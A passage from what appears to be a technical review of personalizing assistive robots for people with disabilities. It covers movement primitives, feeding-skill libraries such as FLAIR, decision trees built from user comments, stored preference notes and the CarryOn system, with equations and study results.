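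In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu and colleagues at Cornell tested fixed constraints in a simulated caregiving system. When the robot fed someone who was watching television, a controller with only fixed constraints met all of the scene's requirements 42.3% of the time. The full system, in which a language model added constraints for the scene, did so 96.1% of the time. Some requirements were matters of courtesy, such as not blocking the television, so the arm was not necessarily dangerous when it failed to meet them all. Even with a perfect description of the scene, the language model found only 89% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the task. The controller could apply 1,000 constraints in under a third of a millisecond, so computing power was not the obstacle.

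Some hazards arise only after the robot has made its plan. Nanavati and colleagues list events that can disrupt a meal, including coughing, partial bites and food falling off the fork. CBTL solves its constraints before the arm moves, so a plan that met them can become wrong halfway to the mouth. Force limits, stop buttons and other safeguards that work during the movement then have to protect the user.

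### Conflicting wishes and wishes without a cutoff

Personal constraints can leave the planner with no solution. CBTL then plans again without any personal constraints, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the robot could first tell the user and offer that plan as an option. *APRICOT* (2024), a system that learns preferences from demonstrations, addresses the same problem, because the layout of a home can make some preferences impossible to satisfy.

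They tested this in Cooking by limiting the ingredients, so that the robot could always make some meal but often not one the user liked. With replanning, it served a meal every time and met the user's preferences in 21% of cases. Without replanning, it served a meal in only 31% of cases but met their preferences 95% of the time, presumably counting only the meals it served. For someone who depends on the robot to eat, a disappointing meal is usually better than none. But dropping all the personal constraints is crude, since a robot that ran out of ketchup would also stop accounting for the user's wish to see the television.

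Madan and colleagues keep every wish but rank them. Their controller satisfies the most important one first, then uses whatever freedom of movement remains for the next, and it learns the order from the user's complaints. Wu and colleagues at Cornell let the robot bend the less important wishes a little. Their controller chooses the joint velocities u that minimize

‖u − u_cmd‖² + Σ sᵢ²

where u_cmd is the movement the skill calls for and sᵢ is the amount by which the robot may fall short of wish i. Squaring makes one large breach cost more than several small ones. The safety constraints have no such allowance, so the robot cannot relax them to fulfill a wish.

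Other wishes have no natural cutoff, such as wanting the robot to be as fast as is safe. If CBTL turned this wish into a minimum speed, it would reject every plan on days when only slower ones were safe, and on other days it would have no reason to exceed the minimum. Silver and colleagues note that such a wish is more naturally expressed as a cost, a quantity the robot minimizes while meeting the constraints.

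Belkhale and colleagues had used their occlusion score in this way. Their planner combined it with a second cost for the share of the food left outside the mouth, so it could choose a slightly more intrusive approach to deliver a bigger bite. In a small user study, people preferred this planner to one that considered only comfort. But the planner needs a weight for each cost, and Silver and colleagues leave open how to combine several costs.

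Asking users to supply the weights may not help. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that people planning with language models found numerical weights confusing, but found it too rigid to treat every wish as a strict rule. Their software, which is not for robots, lets people label each wish as hard or soft, and users rated it as more useful with these labels. A person using a feeding robot could label "no peanuts" as hard and "keep the television in view" as soft, so the robot could give up the television view when no plan met both.

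## Movement primitives and skill libraries: choosing and adjusting a taught motion

Coloring Between the Lines sets where the plate stands and what posture the arm takes above it, and a separate motion program computes the route between postures. Some users also care about the route. Someone who cannot turn their head, for example, might want the spoon to come up from below and to the left, where they can watch it. A caregiver can demonstrate such a route, but replaying a recording always brings the spoon to where the mouth was during the demonstration. A movement primitive stores the taught motion as an equation, so software can change the end point while keeping the motion's general shape.

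### A spring and a fading push

The classic kind is the dynamic movement primitive (DMP), which dates from around 2000. For each direction of the hand's motion, it separately imitates a spring that pulls the hand toward the goal and a damper that slows it down, like the one that stops a door from slamming. These two alone would take the hand directly to the goal. A learned push, called the forcing term, bends the motion into the shape of the demonstration and fades as the motion proceeds.

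Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, a survey of more than 700 papers, give the standard equations, here for one direction:

τ ż = α_z [β_z (g − y) − z] + (g − y₀) f(s)

τ ẏ = z

τ ṡ = −α_s s, starting from s = 1

f(s) = s · Σ wᵢψᵢ(s) / Σ ψᵢ(s), where ψᵢ(s) = exp(−hᵢ(s − cᵢ)²)

A dot means the rate of change over time. The symbols are:

- y is the hand's position, y₀ its start and g its goal. z is its velocity multiplied by τ.
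- τ sets how long the motion takes.
- α_z and β_z set the strength of the spring and damper. With β_z = α_z/4 the hand settles as fast as it can without overshooting, if nothing else pushes it.
- s is a clock that runs down from 1 toward 0, at a rate set by α_s.
- f is the forcing term. Each ψᵢ is a bump centered on the moment cᵢ, with a width set by hᵢ, and the number wᵢ sets the strength and direction of the push around that moment.

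The wᵢ are also called weights, but they belong to one taught motion and not to a neural network, so "shape weights" is a less confusing name. The software can learn them from one demonstration. It puts the recorded positions, velocities and accelerations into the first equation, calculates the push that would have produced them, and fits the wᵢ to that push.

### Why the hand still arrives

Three kinds of number can be personalized: the goal g, the duration τ and the shape weights wᵢ.

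Duration is the easiest adjustment to check. Time appears in these equations only in proportion to τ, so halving τ makes the hand trace the same path at twice the speed and four times the acceleration. A developer can therefore turn a speed limit into a lower limit on τ, although a real arm follows its planned path less closely when it moves fast.

*Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives* (Wong, Thamrongaphichartkul and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that adjusts a taught feeding motion by changing its goal, g. One operator scooped food from a bowl and brought it to the mouth once, while cameras tracked the spoon. The software split the recording into two primitives, one for scooping and one for feeding. Before each trial, the robot uses a marker on the tray to find where to scoop, and a camera locates the user's mouth, whose position becomes g. The final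 tilt of the spoon stays as the operator held it, so a user who needs a different tilt would need another setting or another demonstration.

Whatever the shape weights are, the motion ends at the goal, as long as they are finite. The fraction in f is a weighted average of the wᵢ, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them. Then

|(g − y₀) f(s)| ≤ |g − y₀| · max|wᵢ| · s

and since s shrinks toward zero, so does the push. Only the spring and damper remain, and they come to rest at one place, y = g. An absurd set of shape weights can delay the arrival or send the hand on a long detour, but cannot change where it stops.

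Strictly, s never reaches zero, so the hand keeps getting closer to the goal but has no definite arrival time. *A Reversible Dynamic Movement Primitive formulation* (2020) lists an alternative clock that stops at a fixed time. The guarantee covers only the planned motion, not the food or the person, so if the camera misjudges the mouth's position by 3 cm, the spoon will arrive 3 cm away from the mouth.

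### A small change of goal, a large change of path

The factor (g − y₀) in front of the forcing term makes the shape grow and shrink with the distance from start to goal. If the hand starts at rest, the equations reduce to

y(t) = y₀ + (g − y₀) · u(t/τ)

where u is a fixed curve that the shape weights determine. It starts at 0 and ends at 1, but can go well beyond 1 on the way.

Suppose a caregiver teaches a feeding motion that ends 1 cm to the right of where it began and swings 5 cm to the right along the way to avoid a mug. At the peak of the swing, u is 5. If the user later sits a little differently and the goal is 3 cm to the right of the start, the swing becomes 5 × 3 = 15 cm, so a 2 cm change in the goal moves the peak of the path by 10 cm.

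Other small changes are just as bad. If the goal is straight ahead, the factor is zero, so the detour disappears and the spoon hits the mug. If the goal is 1 cm to the left, the hand swings 5 cm to the left. A range check that allows the goal to move by 2 cm would accept all of these values. The example is realistic, because a bowl usually stands directly in front of the person eating from it, so the sideways distance from bowl to mouth is small. Wong and colleagues use this common form and have to assume that the demonstrated distance is not zero in any direction, because learning the push involves dividing by it.

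*Learning Feedback Terms for Reactive Planning and Control* (2016) describes the same behavior in slightly different notation, multiplying the forcing term by the ratio of the new distance to the demonstrated one. This scaling is useful when the whole motion should grow, as when someone writes the same letter larger, but a detour around a mug should not grow just because the user has moved.

### Repairs, and limits on the path itself

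Gutierrez and colleagues trace one repair to 2008. It takes the distance out of the forcing term:

τ ż = K(g − y) − Dz − K(g − y₀)s + K f(s)

K is the stiffness of the spring and D the damping. The third term cancels the spring's pull at the start, when s = 1, so that the hand does not jerk, and then fades. The shape no longer depends on the distance to the goal. With the damping chosen to prevent overshoot, changing the goal by some amount shifts each point of the path by between zero and that amount, in the same direction. For the mug, this gives:

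| Sideways distance from start to goal | Peak of the swing, common form | Peak of the swing, repaired form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm right, as taught | 5 cm right | 5 cm right |
| 3 cm right | 15 cm right | 5 to 7 cm right |
| 0 | No swing | 4 to 5 cm right |
| 1 cm left | 5 cm left | 3 to 5 cm right |

In the repaired form, limiting how far the goal may move also limits how far the path may move, so validation tests of the taught path give engineers some evidence about nearby paths. In the common form, those tests may provide very little evidence about nearby paths.

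A 2009 version by Hoffmann and colleagues also avoids the trouble with short distances. According to the survey, its paths do not depend on the choice of coordinate axes, and it can include an extra push that steers the hand around obstacles.

Scherzinger, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Macro Programming on Assistive Robotic Manipulators*, scale only the part of the push that points toward the goal and leave the sideways part as recorded. They designed their method for people who steer an assistive arm by joystick and want to record repetitive motions themselves, such as scratching an itchy knee or sorting things on a desk. The user chooses among three ways of replaying a recording:

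- A local skill repeats the motion from wherever the hand is now.
- A global skill returns to the place and hand angle where the recording ended.
- A hybrid skill returns to that place but adapts the motion to the hand's present angle, which is convenient for putting things down.

The user also chooses the duration. These choices are small and easy to understand, but the user can record any path the joystick allows, and no developer has tested that path.

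Even the repaired equation contains no information about mugs, laptops or faces. If the taught path clears the mug by 1 cm, a permitted 2 cm change of goal can eliminate that clearance. When the primitive describes only the hand, as in both of these systems, it also doesn't specify where the elbow goes. A personalized motion therefore needs limits on its path as well as on its parameters.

The simplest way to enforce the limits is to calculate the whole path before the arm moves and reject it if any point on it, or any part of the arm, would leave the permitted space. This works as long as the goal does not move. Wong and colleagues' robot locates the mouth only once, so it cannot respond if the user turns away or closes their mouth. They plan to add continuous tracking and to retract the spoon when the mouth closes. But once the goal g follows a moving head, the robot cannot calculate the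 full path in advance and has to enforce the limits during the motion.

*Constrained Dynamic Movement Primitives for Safe Learning of Motor Skills* (2022) combines DMPs with barrier functions for this purpose. A barrier function is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge, and the controller keeps it from becoming negative. The hand may no longer reach its goal if the region's edge lies in the way. When the hand is moving a spoon near a face, stopping short is usually better than crossing that edge.

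### Several demonstrations instead of one

One demonstration does not show which parts of a motion matter. A caregiver who brings a cup to someone's mouth ten times may vary the route by several centimeters but always arrive at nearly the same angle. A probabilistic movement primitive records this variation by storing a distribution of motions. It describes each demonstration by a list of numbers w, so that the position at time t is φ(t)ᵀw, where φ(t) contains the values of a fixed set of curves at that time. It then calculates the average μ of these lists across all the demonstrations and their covariance Σ, which records how the numbers vary together.

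To meet a new target y* at time T, the software conditions the distribution on it, which means asking what the motions that pass through y* look like on average:

μ′ = μ + Σφ(T) · (y* − φ(T)ᵀμ) / (φ(T)ᵀΣφ(T) + σ²)

The bracketed term is the distance from the average end point to the new one, and σ² sets how precisely the motion must reach the new end point. The rest of the path changes as it tended to in the demonstrations. If the caregiver approached from higher up whenever the mouth was higher, the robot will too.

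Here too, a small change in the goal can cause a larger change in the path. Suppose the demonstrated end points varied by about 1 cm and the midpoints by 3 cm, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. If σ is small, moving the target by 2 cm then moves the midpoint by 0.8 × 3 × 2 = 4.8 cm. The formula also produces a path to a target 20 cm from anything the caregiver demonstrated, although the demonstrations contain almost no information about how to reach it. A developer can at least measure how many standard deviations a target is from the average demonstrated end point and reject distant targets.

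Pignat and Calinon (2017), in *Learning adaptive dressing assistance from human demonstration*, use a related statistical model for dressing. It stores how the robot's commands vary together with sensor readings of the person, so the robot can adapt the motion to different bodies.

### Trials with people

Wong and colleagues showed that their feeding sequence works on a real arm, but they report no success rate. Two older studies give numbers.

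Joshi, Koganti and Shibata (2019), in *A Framework for Robotic Clothing Assistance by Imitation Learning*, had a two-armed robot put a sleeveless shirt on seated people. An expert first moved the robot's arms through the task on a mannequin. For each new person, a depth camera located the fingertips and elbows, and their positions set the start and goal of the primitives that pull the shirt up the arms. Joshi and colleagues chose the repaired equation because the common one can produce very high accelerations. They used a different statistical model for the motion from the elbows to the torso, where the shirt passes over the head.

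Ten healthy people each did the task ten times. The robot succeeded in 93 of the 100 trials, taking about 45 seconds each, and no participant had fewer than eight successes. Some trials failed because the shirt slipped out of the grippers. Changing only the start and goal was thus enough to adapt a motion from a mannequin to ten different people, at least for the arms. But the 93% success rate is for the whole task, including the part without DMPs, and participants had to face the robot and hold their arms straight, which many people who need help with dressing cannot do.

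In *Learning by Demonstration for Motion Planning of Upper-Limb Exoskeletons*, Lauretti, Cordella and colleagues (2018) worked with four people who have limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, which weakens the muscles of the shoulders and hips. Their robot is worn on the arm and moves it, and the primitives describe its joint angles. The participants moved a light ball, poured and drank, three times each, with the objects in three different positions. They started each movement by turning their head one way and could abort it by turning the other way.

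All trials succeeded, and the hand came within 3.9 mm of its target on average when reaching for the glass. In simulation the method also succeeded every time, compared with 71% and 85% for two conventional planners. However, success was defined narrowly for drinking trials, which counted if the hand reached the glass within 15 mm and at roughly the right angle, with the arm's joints inside their natural range. This definition did not include how well the glass reached the mouth.

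In this system, a small neural network, trained beforehand on data from a healthy volunteer, takes the object's position as input and outputs both the shape weights and the target angles. The convergence argument holds for any shape weights the network might produce, but if the target is wrong, the arm would reach it just as dependably.

### FLAIR: seven skills and a language model

No single motion will pick up both a strawberry and spaghetti, however well its parameters are tuned to the user, so a feeding robot needs several skills and a way to choose among them. *FLAIR* (Jenamani, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a library of seven skills, which FEAST later adapted. Four pick up or coat food: skewer, twirl, scoop and dip. The other three prepare it: group scattered noodles into a pile, push an item aside, and cut.

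Engineers wrote each of these skills as a routine with a few numbers supplied by the camera, not as a DMP. To skewer an item, for example, the robot needs its center and the direction of its long side, and turns the fork at right angles to that side so that the tines don't miss. To twirl noodles, it lowers the fork into the densest part and makes two full turns. The routines are the same for every user, and personalization consists of choosing which food comes next.

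FLAIR makes the choice in two stages. First, hand-written rules determine which skills the robot would need for each item. If noodles lie in a dense pile, the robot can twirl them right away, but if they are scattered and a meatball is in the way, it has to push the meatball aside, group the noodles and then twirl them. The language model GPT-4V then receives the user's wish, the foods on the plate, the bites so far, the portions left and the number of skills each item would need, and chooses the next bite.

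In one example, the user wants to alternate between foods and has just eaten chicken. The robot would need one skill for broccoli and three for fettuccine. The model still picks fettuccine because five portions of it are left, compared with two of broccoli.

Jenamani and colleagues showed photographs of six meals to 42 people without mobility limitations and asked how they would like a robot to feed them each one. They then ran their system, FLAIR, with the two most common strong preferences for each meal, and with none. Participants rated FLAIR as following preferences better than a version that always took the easiest bite, except where the easiest order was the preferred one. FLAIR also picked up more food than a version that ignored how much effort each bite took. The higher preference ratings are unsurprising, since the easiest-bite version did not take preferences into account. The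 study also did not test people who depend on a robot to eat.

The test of the hand-written rules is more informative. Human annotators marked the right next action in photographs of the plates. The rules agreed with them in 82% of cases, compared with 72% for an image classifier trained on such photographs and 52% for GPT-4V, which decided by itself from ten examples. The GPT-4V result is from 2024, and a current model would probably do much better. But the rules, like FEAST's behavior trees, are easier for an engineer to read.

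One woman with multiple sclerosis also used FLAIR to eat a meal. She wanted all the celery with ranch dressing first, then plain watermelon, then strawberries with chocolate sauce, and the robot followed that order. She said she often keeps such wishes from her caregivers to avoid burdening them.

With a fixed library, the language model can choose the wrong food but cannot invent a movement. This limits the harm its mistakes can do, though not for every user. Jenamani and colleagues report that the model sometimes overlooked information in its instructions, such as the portions left. In another example they describe, a user asks, "Please don't feed me any meatballs," and the robot pushes the meatballs aside, then twirls the spaghetti with the same fork. If the user is allergic to meatballs rather than merely disliking them, this could harm them.

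### Foods that the library does not cover

FLAIR sorts everything on the plate into seven categories: meat or seafood, fruit, vegetable, sauce, noodles, semisolid, and food that needs cutting. The category determines which skills the robot considers. An unfamiliar food must go into one of these categories, even if none fits well. A firm pear and an overripe one are both fruit, so the robot skewers both, and the soft one may slide off the fork. If the robot tries again, it will repeat the same motion. Jenamani and colleagues list slipping food and items too tough to cut among the failures they saw. The robot may also fail to find an unfamiliar food, because its detector relied on descriptions the developers wrote for particular foods, such as "banana piece".

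*SAVOR* (2025) improves selection among six of FLAIR's skills by estimating a food's physical properties from sight and touch. GPT-4V uses these estimates and a history of earlier attempts to choose a skill, so the robot can try scooping a food after failing to skewer it. The ten test dishes included foods that were not in the training data. The skills themselves stay the same, so the robot has no other skill to try if all six fail on a new food.

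Adding skills to a robot's library helps only if the robot can perform them. Auger (2026), in a thesis on robot feeding with spoken preferences, tested a model's choices among seven ways of picking up food in 25 simulated meals, but the real arm, which held an ordinary table fork, could perform only two skills, skewering and scraping. The same problem applies to Ko's ramen. FLAIR twirls noodles with a motorized fork that turns and tilts by itself, because ordinary arms have trouble making these movements in a small space. Adding "twirl" to another robot's library may therefore require changing its hardware.

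A caregiver could instead teach the robot a new skill by demonstration and store it as a movement primitive. Software could then check the fork's path before the first attempt. But whether the food stays on the fork depends on its weight, moisture and firmness, which the equation doesn't include, so someone would have to test the motion with real food.

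## Written preferences turned into decision trees for people with paralysis

A skilled robot still needs to know what its user wants, and people who tire quickly or speak with difficulty cannot state a preference for every object and situation. A language model can fill some of the gaps by writing a general rule from a few examples or remarks. The rule can stay as text that a language model reads each time the robot plans, or software can turn it into a fixed structure that people check beforehand.

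### Tidying rules from a few examples

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a wheeled robot with one arm that picks things up off the floor and puts them away. The user typed a few examples: yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, dark purple and black shirts in the closet. The language model GPT-3 summarized these as "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet." When asked where to put a beige shirt, GPT-3 received only this summary and chose the drawer.

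This preference note also makes objects easier for the robot to recognize, because the software only has to tell light clothing from dark. The image classifier correctly classified 95.5% of objects when choosing among the two to five categories from a summary, compared with 70.7% when choosing among the names of all the objects in the scene.

The team wrote 96 test scenarios, each with some examples and an equal number of new objects to place:

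| What the language model received | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| No examples, so it relied on common sense | 45.6% |
| The user's examples | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A person's summary of the examples | 97.5% |

Better summaries would thus have prevented most of the remaining errors. The model sometimes listed the examples one by one instead of naming a category, or merged "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers". Anyone who reads the summary can spot such mistakes, and a current model would probably make fewer.

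The real robot put 85.0% of 240 objects in the right place. The language model chose correctly for every object that the overhead camera had located, so the failures came from finding, recognizing and handling objects. A wrong summary that sends a shirt to the wrong drawer matters less than a wrong rule about how fast a robot approaches someone who cannot move away.

### From a remark to a rule with a reason

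At the University of Pittsburgh, Shankar and colleagues turn users' comments into rules for a mobile robot that fetches things in a kitchen. The rules control the robot's speed, how often it tells the user what it is doing, and how far it stays from the user. The software starts with the user's medical background, a list of the task's phases, the permitted values of each setting, and the user's comments after seeing the robot work with its default settings.

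A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first sorts the comments into categories from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a clinical standard for describing how a disability affects daily life. The categories include surroundings, habits and "client factors", such as muscle weakness or a person's beliefs.

This step exists because the same complaint can have different causes. Someone who complains that a fast robot scared them may need a slower one so they have time to move an arm out of the way. Another person might accept the same speed if the robot announced itself before approaching.

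The model then writes a default value for each setting, any exceptions, and a reason for each. In the study's format, the remark about speed could lead to this:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Clinical interpretation | Client factors: a fast approach makes the user feel unsafe |
| Rule | Speed is medium by default. If the robot is approaching the user, speed is low, because a fast approach frightened the user |
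| Decision tree | Is the robot approaching the user? Yes: low. No: medium |

The model works through the task one phase at a time, using its conclusions from earlier phases. It then converts the list into three decision trees, one for each setting. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which each branch ends in a permitted value. The reasons stay in the list, where a user or therapist can read them and object. For example, if the list gives fear as the reason for a "low" speed but the user needed time to move an arm, they can see the mistake even though the speed is right.

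The model may produce different trees from the same remark, so the software runs the whole process ten times. A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, acts as a judge and scores every tree on three criteria:

- Each question concerns exactly one observable fact.
- Each question has separate branches for yes and no.
- Every path ends in a permitted value.

A tree gets 5 points per criterion if the judge finds no violations and 1 point if it finds four or more, so a set of three flawless trees scores 45. The software keeps the highest-scoring set, or the earliest if there is a tie. If none of the ten sets is flawless, the process stops and a person has to review the result.

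Ordinary code could check the last two criteria exactly, without a language model. The tie-break also discards useful information. For example, all ten sets could score 45, though seven might slow the robot near the user while three keep the speed and add notifications. That disagreement would be a good reason to ask the user what the remark meant, but the software takes the earliest set.

### Why a tree is easier to check than a note

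A decision tree with n yes-or-no questions has n + 1 leaves, so a tree that sets speed using three questions has only four possible outcomes. A caregiver can read all four in a minute.

Developers can also test the leaves without knowing what any user will say. For one part of their study, Shankar and colleagues needed 153 comparisons to cover every pair of robot configurations, and 153 is the number of pairs among 18:

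18 × 17 / 2 = 153

If those 18 are all the combinations of the three settings, even a tree the model writes badly can only select one of them. Testers could try all 18 in advance. They could also test the changes from one combination to another, because a robot that suddenly slows down may spill what it is carrying.

A free-text note has no fixed list of options. In *MobiAgent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three different wordings to ask a robot to put three soda cans from the living room in the kitchen trash. A planner that could describe its steps freely produced plans of 6, 12 and 3 steps. A planner that used the same language model but had to choose each step from a fixed list of skills produced 12 steps every time.

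Consistent plans can still be wrong. When asked for two bottles of beer, the planner with the fixed list included only one in its plans for two of the three wordings. It replans after every step, so it might have detected the missing bottle later.

A wording that works well for one task is also a poor guide to what will work for the next. Watts and Cui found that changing "eggplant" to "purple eggplant" raised a VLA's success rate by 61 percentage points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another.

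The Pittsburgh trees avoid this problem because the language model finishes its work before the robot moves. If the supplier later replaced the model, the stored trees would stay the same. The robot still has to answer the questions in them. It can calculate whether it is approaching the user from its planned path and the user's position, but a question such as "Is the user tense?" would require a detector, whose mistakes could lead to the wrong leaf. The study instructed the language model to use physically observable questions but did not test whether a robot can answer them reliably.

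None of the three trees can express a route, such as a user's wish for the robot to come around by the window. Text works better for such open-ended preferences, as it does for TidyBot's rule about light-colored clothes and the summary of a user's taste in sauces in Coloring Between the Lines. A developer could use both, with trees for anything that affects how the robot moves near the body.

### The effort of stating preferences

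Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis took part in the study. They averaged 48.1 out of 91 on a standard measure of independence in movement and self-care. They watched recorded videos of a Stretch 3, a slim wheeled robot with one arm, fetching things for a meal. Each participant then stated preferences in three ways, in varying order:

| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
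| Questionnaire | Chose levels for the settings in seven parts of the task | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Chose between two configurations, up to 153 times | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 comparisons |
| Own words | Spoke or typed comments on each phase of the task | 6 min 16 s |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken almost two hours. The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words and averaged 73. Participants found commenting easier than comparing pairs on every scale of a standard workload questionnaire.

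But comparing every possible pair is the most laborious version of that method. Other versions use only the most informative pairs. Shankar and colleagues argue that even these would demand too much of people with paralysis, though they did not test any of them.

The questionnaire is a stronger alternative to commenting, since it took two minutes less. Participants rated commenting as less mentally and physically demanding, but its average ratings for effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who had just finished the exhausting comparisons. Without that person's ratings, commenting also scored better on effort and frustration. With ten participants, one person's ratings can reverse such a small difference.

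They also point out that researchers have to write a new questionnaire for every new robot ability, whereas people can comment on anything. That argument gets stronger as the number of settings grows. For three settings, a short menu like the Washington team's may be just as easy.

### Checks by therapists, users and the judge

Shankar and colleagues found that the conversion into trees preserved all 42 rules. To test the judge, they introduced faults into 360 trees and compared its scores with the number of faults introduced. The judge's accuracy was 96.94%.

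These checks cover only the form of the trees, so people must decide whether a rule is wise. The judge is instructed to ignore clinical logic and could give full marks to a tree that sets the speed to high whenever the robot approaches a frightened user.

Three independent occupational therapists, averaging six years of experience, rated the model's clinical interpretations and later rated whether the finished trees avoided risks and matched what the user had asked for. The study reports a "consensus" of 93.3% for the interpretations and 90.0% for the trees, based on how often the therapists' ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. These figures measure agreement, not how safe the trees are, although Shankar and colleagues describe the ratings themselves as strongly favorable.

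Participants also reviewed the trees made from their own comments. Most considered the values appropriate, understood what the robot would do and were willing to use it. However, they were approving a description, and a person who agrees to "low" speed can still find it too fast when the robot rolls toward the wheelchair.

The trees have never controlled a robot. In the videos, the robot drove and sent notifications by itself, but a person operated its arm remotely. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which people reacted similarly to videos and real robots during simple tasks. That may not hold for fear, which depends on having a machine close to the body. The task also involved no physical contact, so the study offers little evidence about feeding or washing.

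Everyone in the study could speak or type. The software handled small speech-recognition errors for participants with mildly slurred speech, but larger ones would lead to errors in the rules. The researchers did not compare the trees with the settings participants had chosen in the questionnaire, so it is unknown which method captures people's wishes more accurately.

### Notes that accumulate

A robot that works in someone's home for years will collect many notes, and even a correct note is useless if the language model doesn't use it. Kwon, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2026) with Memento, a set of 438 household tasks for a simulated robot. In the first stage, the instructions gave every detail, including which mug was the user's favorite. Later, the robot was given the same tasks with vaguer instructions, such as to put "my favorite mug" on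 the table, and had to find the missing details in its records.

GPT-4o completed 95.0% of the tasks with full instructions, 85.1% of those that depended on one record and 63.9% of those that depended on two. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the corresponding rates were 94.0%, 63.7% and 33.3%. The simulation gave the models perfect vision and movement, and the five records the software supplied always included the right ones, so the failures came from how the models used the records. Supplying more records made the results worse.

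The models handled single objects fairly well but had trouble with routines that involve several objects and places. They often relied on common sense instead of the user's preferences. In one example from *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, the user likes toys on the bench at playtime, but the robot put them on a table in the TV room. Performance improved when the researchers moved personal facts from the full records into a structured profile that linked each user to particular objects, places and routines.

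These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better. But *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that newer chat models still followed users' preferences less well as the conversation history grew, and the decline was clearest in the GPT-5 series.

Decision trees don't have this weakness while the robot is running, because software follows the branches the same way however many there are. A long history could still cause problems earlier, when a language model writes the rules.

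### Notes that go out of date

Preferences also change, and a confident note can then be worse than none. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, simulated 40 users with unusual tastes who asked a household robot for things such as a favorite drink. Halfway through, the users' preferences changed. The robot had a chance to learn the new ones, and the researchers then tested it without further feedback:

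| How the robot learned | Success rate after the change |
|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% |
| Asked questions before acting | 35.7% |
| Received corrections after mistakes | 68.3% |
| Both | 68.8% |

The robot that only asked beforehand did worse than the one with no memory. It asked when it was unsure, but a note that the user liked Coke removed its uncertainty, so it kept serving Coke when the user now wanted Sprite. In a second test, on online shopping, the same method scored 56.0%, compared with 27.0% for having no memory, so outdated notes are not always this harmful.

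Liang and colleagues also derive how the number of mistakes grows. Suppose a user makes T requests and changes preferences K times. Suppose also that a share γ of the requests is ambiguous, and that the robot asks k questions about each of those, with m possible answers. If it also corrects its notes after the first mistake that follows each change, the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

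K + γT · m⁻ᵏ

The first term is about one mistake per change. The second shrinks quickly with more questions, and three yes-or-no questions reduce the errors on ambiguous requests by a factor of eight. Without corrections after mistakes, the number of errors grows in proportion to T, because the robot cannot detect the change.

The result assumes that every question splits the remaining possibilities evenly and that one correction is enough to fix the note. Real corrections can be harder, as when Whitneck needed five attempts to change how FEAST detected the end of a sip. One mistake per change is tolerable if it means a wrong drink but not if it means a collision, so someone has to review the stored values for settings that affect safety before they cause a mistake.

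The Pittsburgh decision trees change only when the user goes through the process again. The therapists objected that the robot could not reduce its notifications as the user got used to it. Shankar and colleagues chose this design because a language model that guesses how someone's preferences will develop may invent things. Commenting takes about six minutes, so a user could repeat it every few months or after a change in health. CarryOn instead keeps a profile for each user and revises its notes during conversation. Wang and colleagues report that the robot followed revised preferences in 20 of 24 subtasks.

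### Notes applied in the wrong situation

A written preference can be up to date and still not apply to the situation. Liang and colleagues give the example of a user who normally likes Coke but prefers tea when sleepy. Studies of chat assistants suggest that language models often miss such distinctions. In *PairPref* (2026), eight models kept applying stored preferences when they should have set them aside. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that stored files helped an assistant keep up with changed preferences but not tell contexts apart, so it applied a preference from one context in another.

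Models can also read too much into a passing remark. In tests for *Remembered as Brief* (2026), users mentioned while discussing something else that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the resulting notes included the remark, in one case as a general instruction to use gentle language and avoid making tasks feel overwhelming. Both these notes and stored requests for short answers led models to leave out critical information without telling the user.

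If a decision tree treats safety warnings as ordinary notifications, a user's request for fewer notifications could also silence the robot's warning that a cup is hot. Developers should therefore keep such warnings outside the settings that a preference can change.

A tree at least shows when each preference applies. A tree with the question "Is the robot approaching the user?" applies the slow speed only during an approach. If the language model had made "low" the default for the whole kitchen, the user could see that in the tree before the robot took twice as long to fetch lunch.

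## CarryOn: remembering objects and users around an unchanged manipulation policy

To serve lunch the way someone likes it, a robot also has to know where the food is, even when other people have moved it without telling the robot. CarryOn (Wang et al., October 2026) keeps written records of its users and the places around it, and uses them to decide what a frozen VLA should do next. A safety filter checks the VLA's movements, and a separate routine picks up objects the VLA has dropped.

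The developers fine-tuned the VLA beforehand for each set of tasks, such as opening lids and picking up food. A language model called the planner chooses the VLA's instructions. The developers prompt it to copy them word for word from a fixed list, which guards against the failures Watts and Cui found when they reworded instructions. A preference note can therefore affect the arm only by changing which listed instruction the planner chooses next.

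### One request for lunch

In one demonstration, the robot had stored its user's vegetarian preference, and the user said only "Serve me food." The robot had also recorded a carrot in a frying pan under a pink lid, but someone had since replaced the carrot with meat.

1. The planner received the request, the user's profile, the record of objects, a camera image and the list of instructions.
2. It told the VLA to open the lid. It could not yet tell the VLA to pick up the carrot, because the planner has to label every step "observe" or "act", and the software rejects any plan in which another step depends on an "observe" step.
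3. A second model, the Visual Judge, compared images from before and after and reported meat. Its prompt tells it to describe what has appeared as if to someone who does not know what the robot is looking for. Otherwise it might report the carrot it expected.
4. The software now rejected any plan that did not correct the record, so the planner replaced the carrot with meat.
5. The planner compared the meat with the user's profile and declined to serve it.

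In the other run, the pan did contain a carrot. The arm carried it around a rice cooker, and when the carrot fell back into the pan, the arm used the recovery routine to pick it up again. Wang and colleagues describe only one run of each kind, so the demonstrations show that the parts can work together but not how often they do.

Ordinary code enforces the second and fourth steps. The fifth step and several of CarryOn's other rules depend on a language model following its prompt.

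### Writing and replacing object locations

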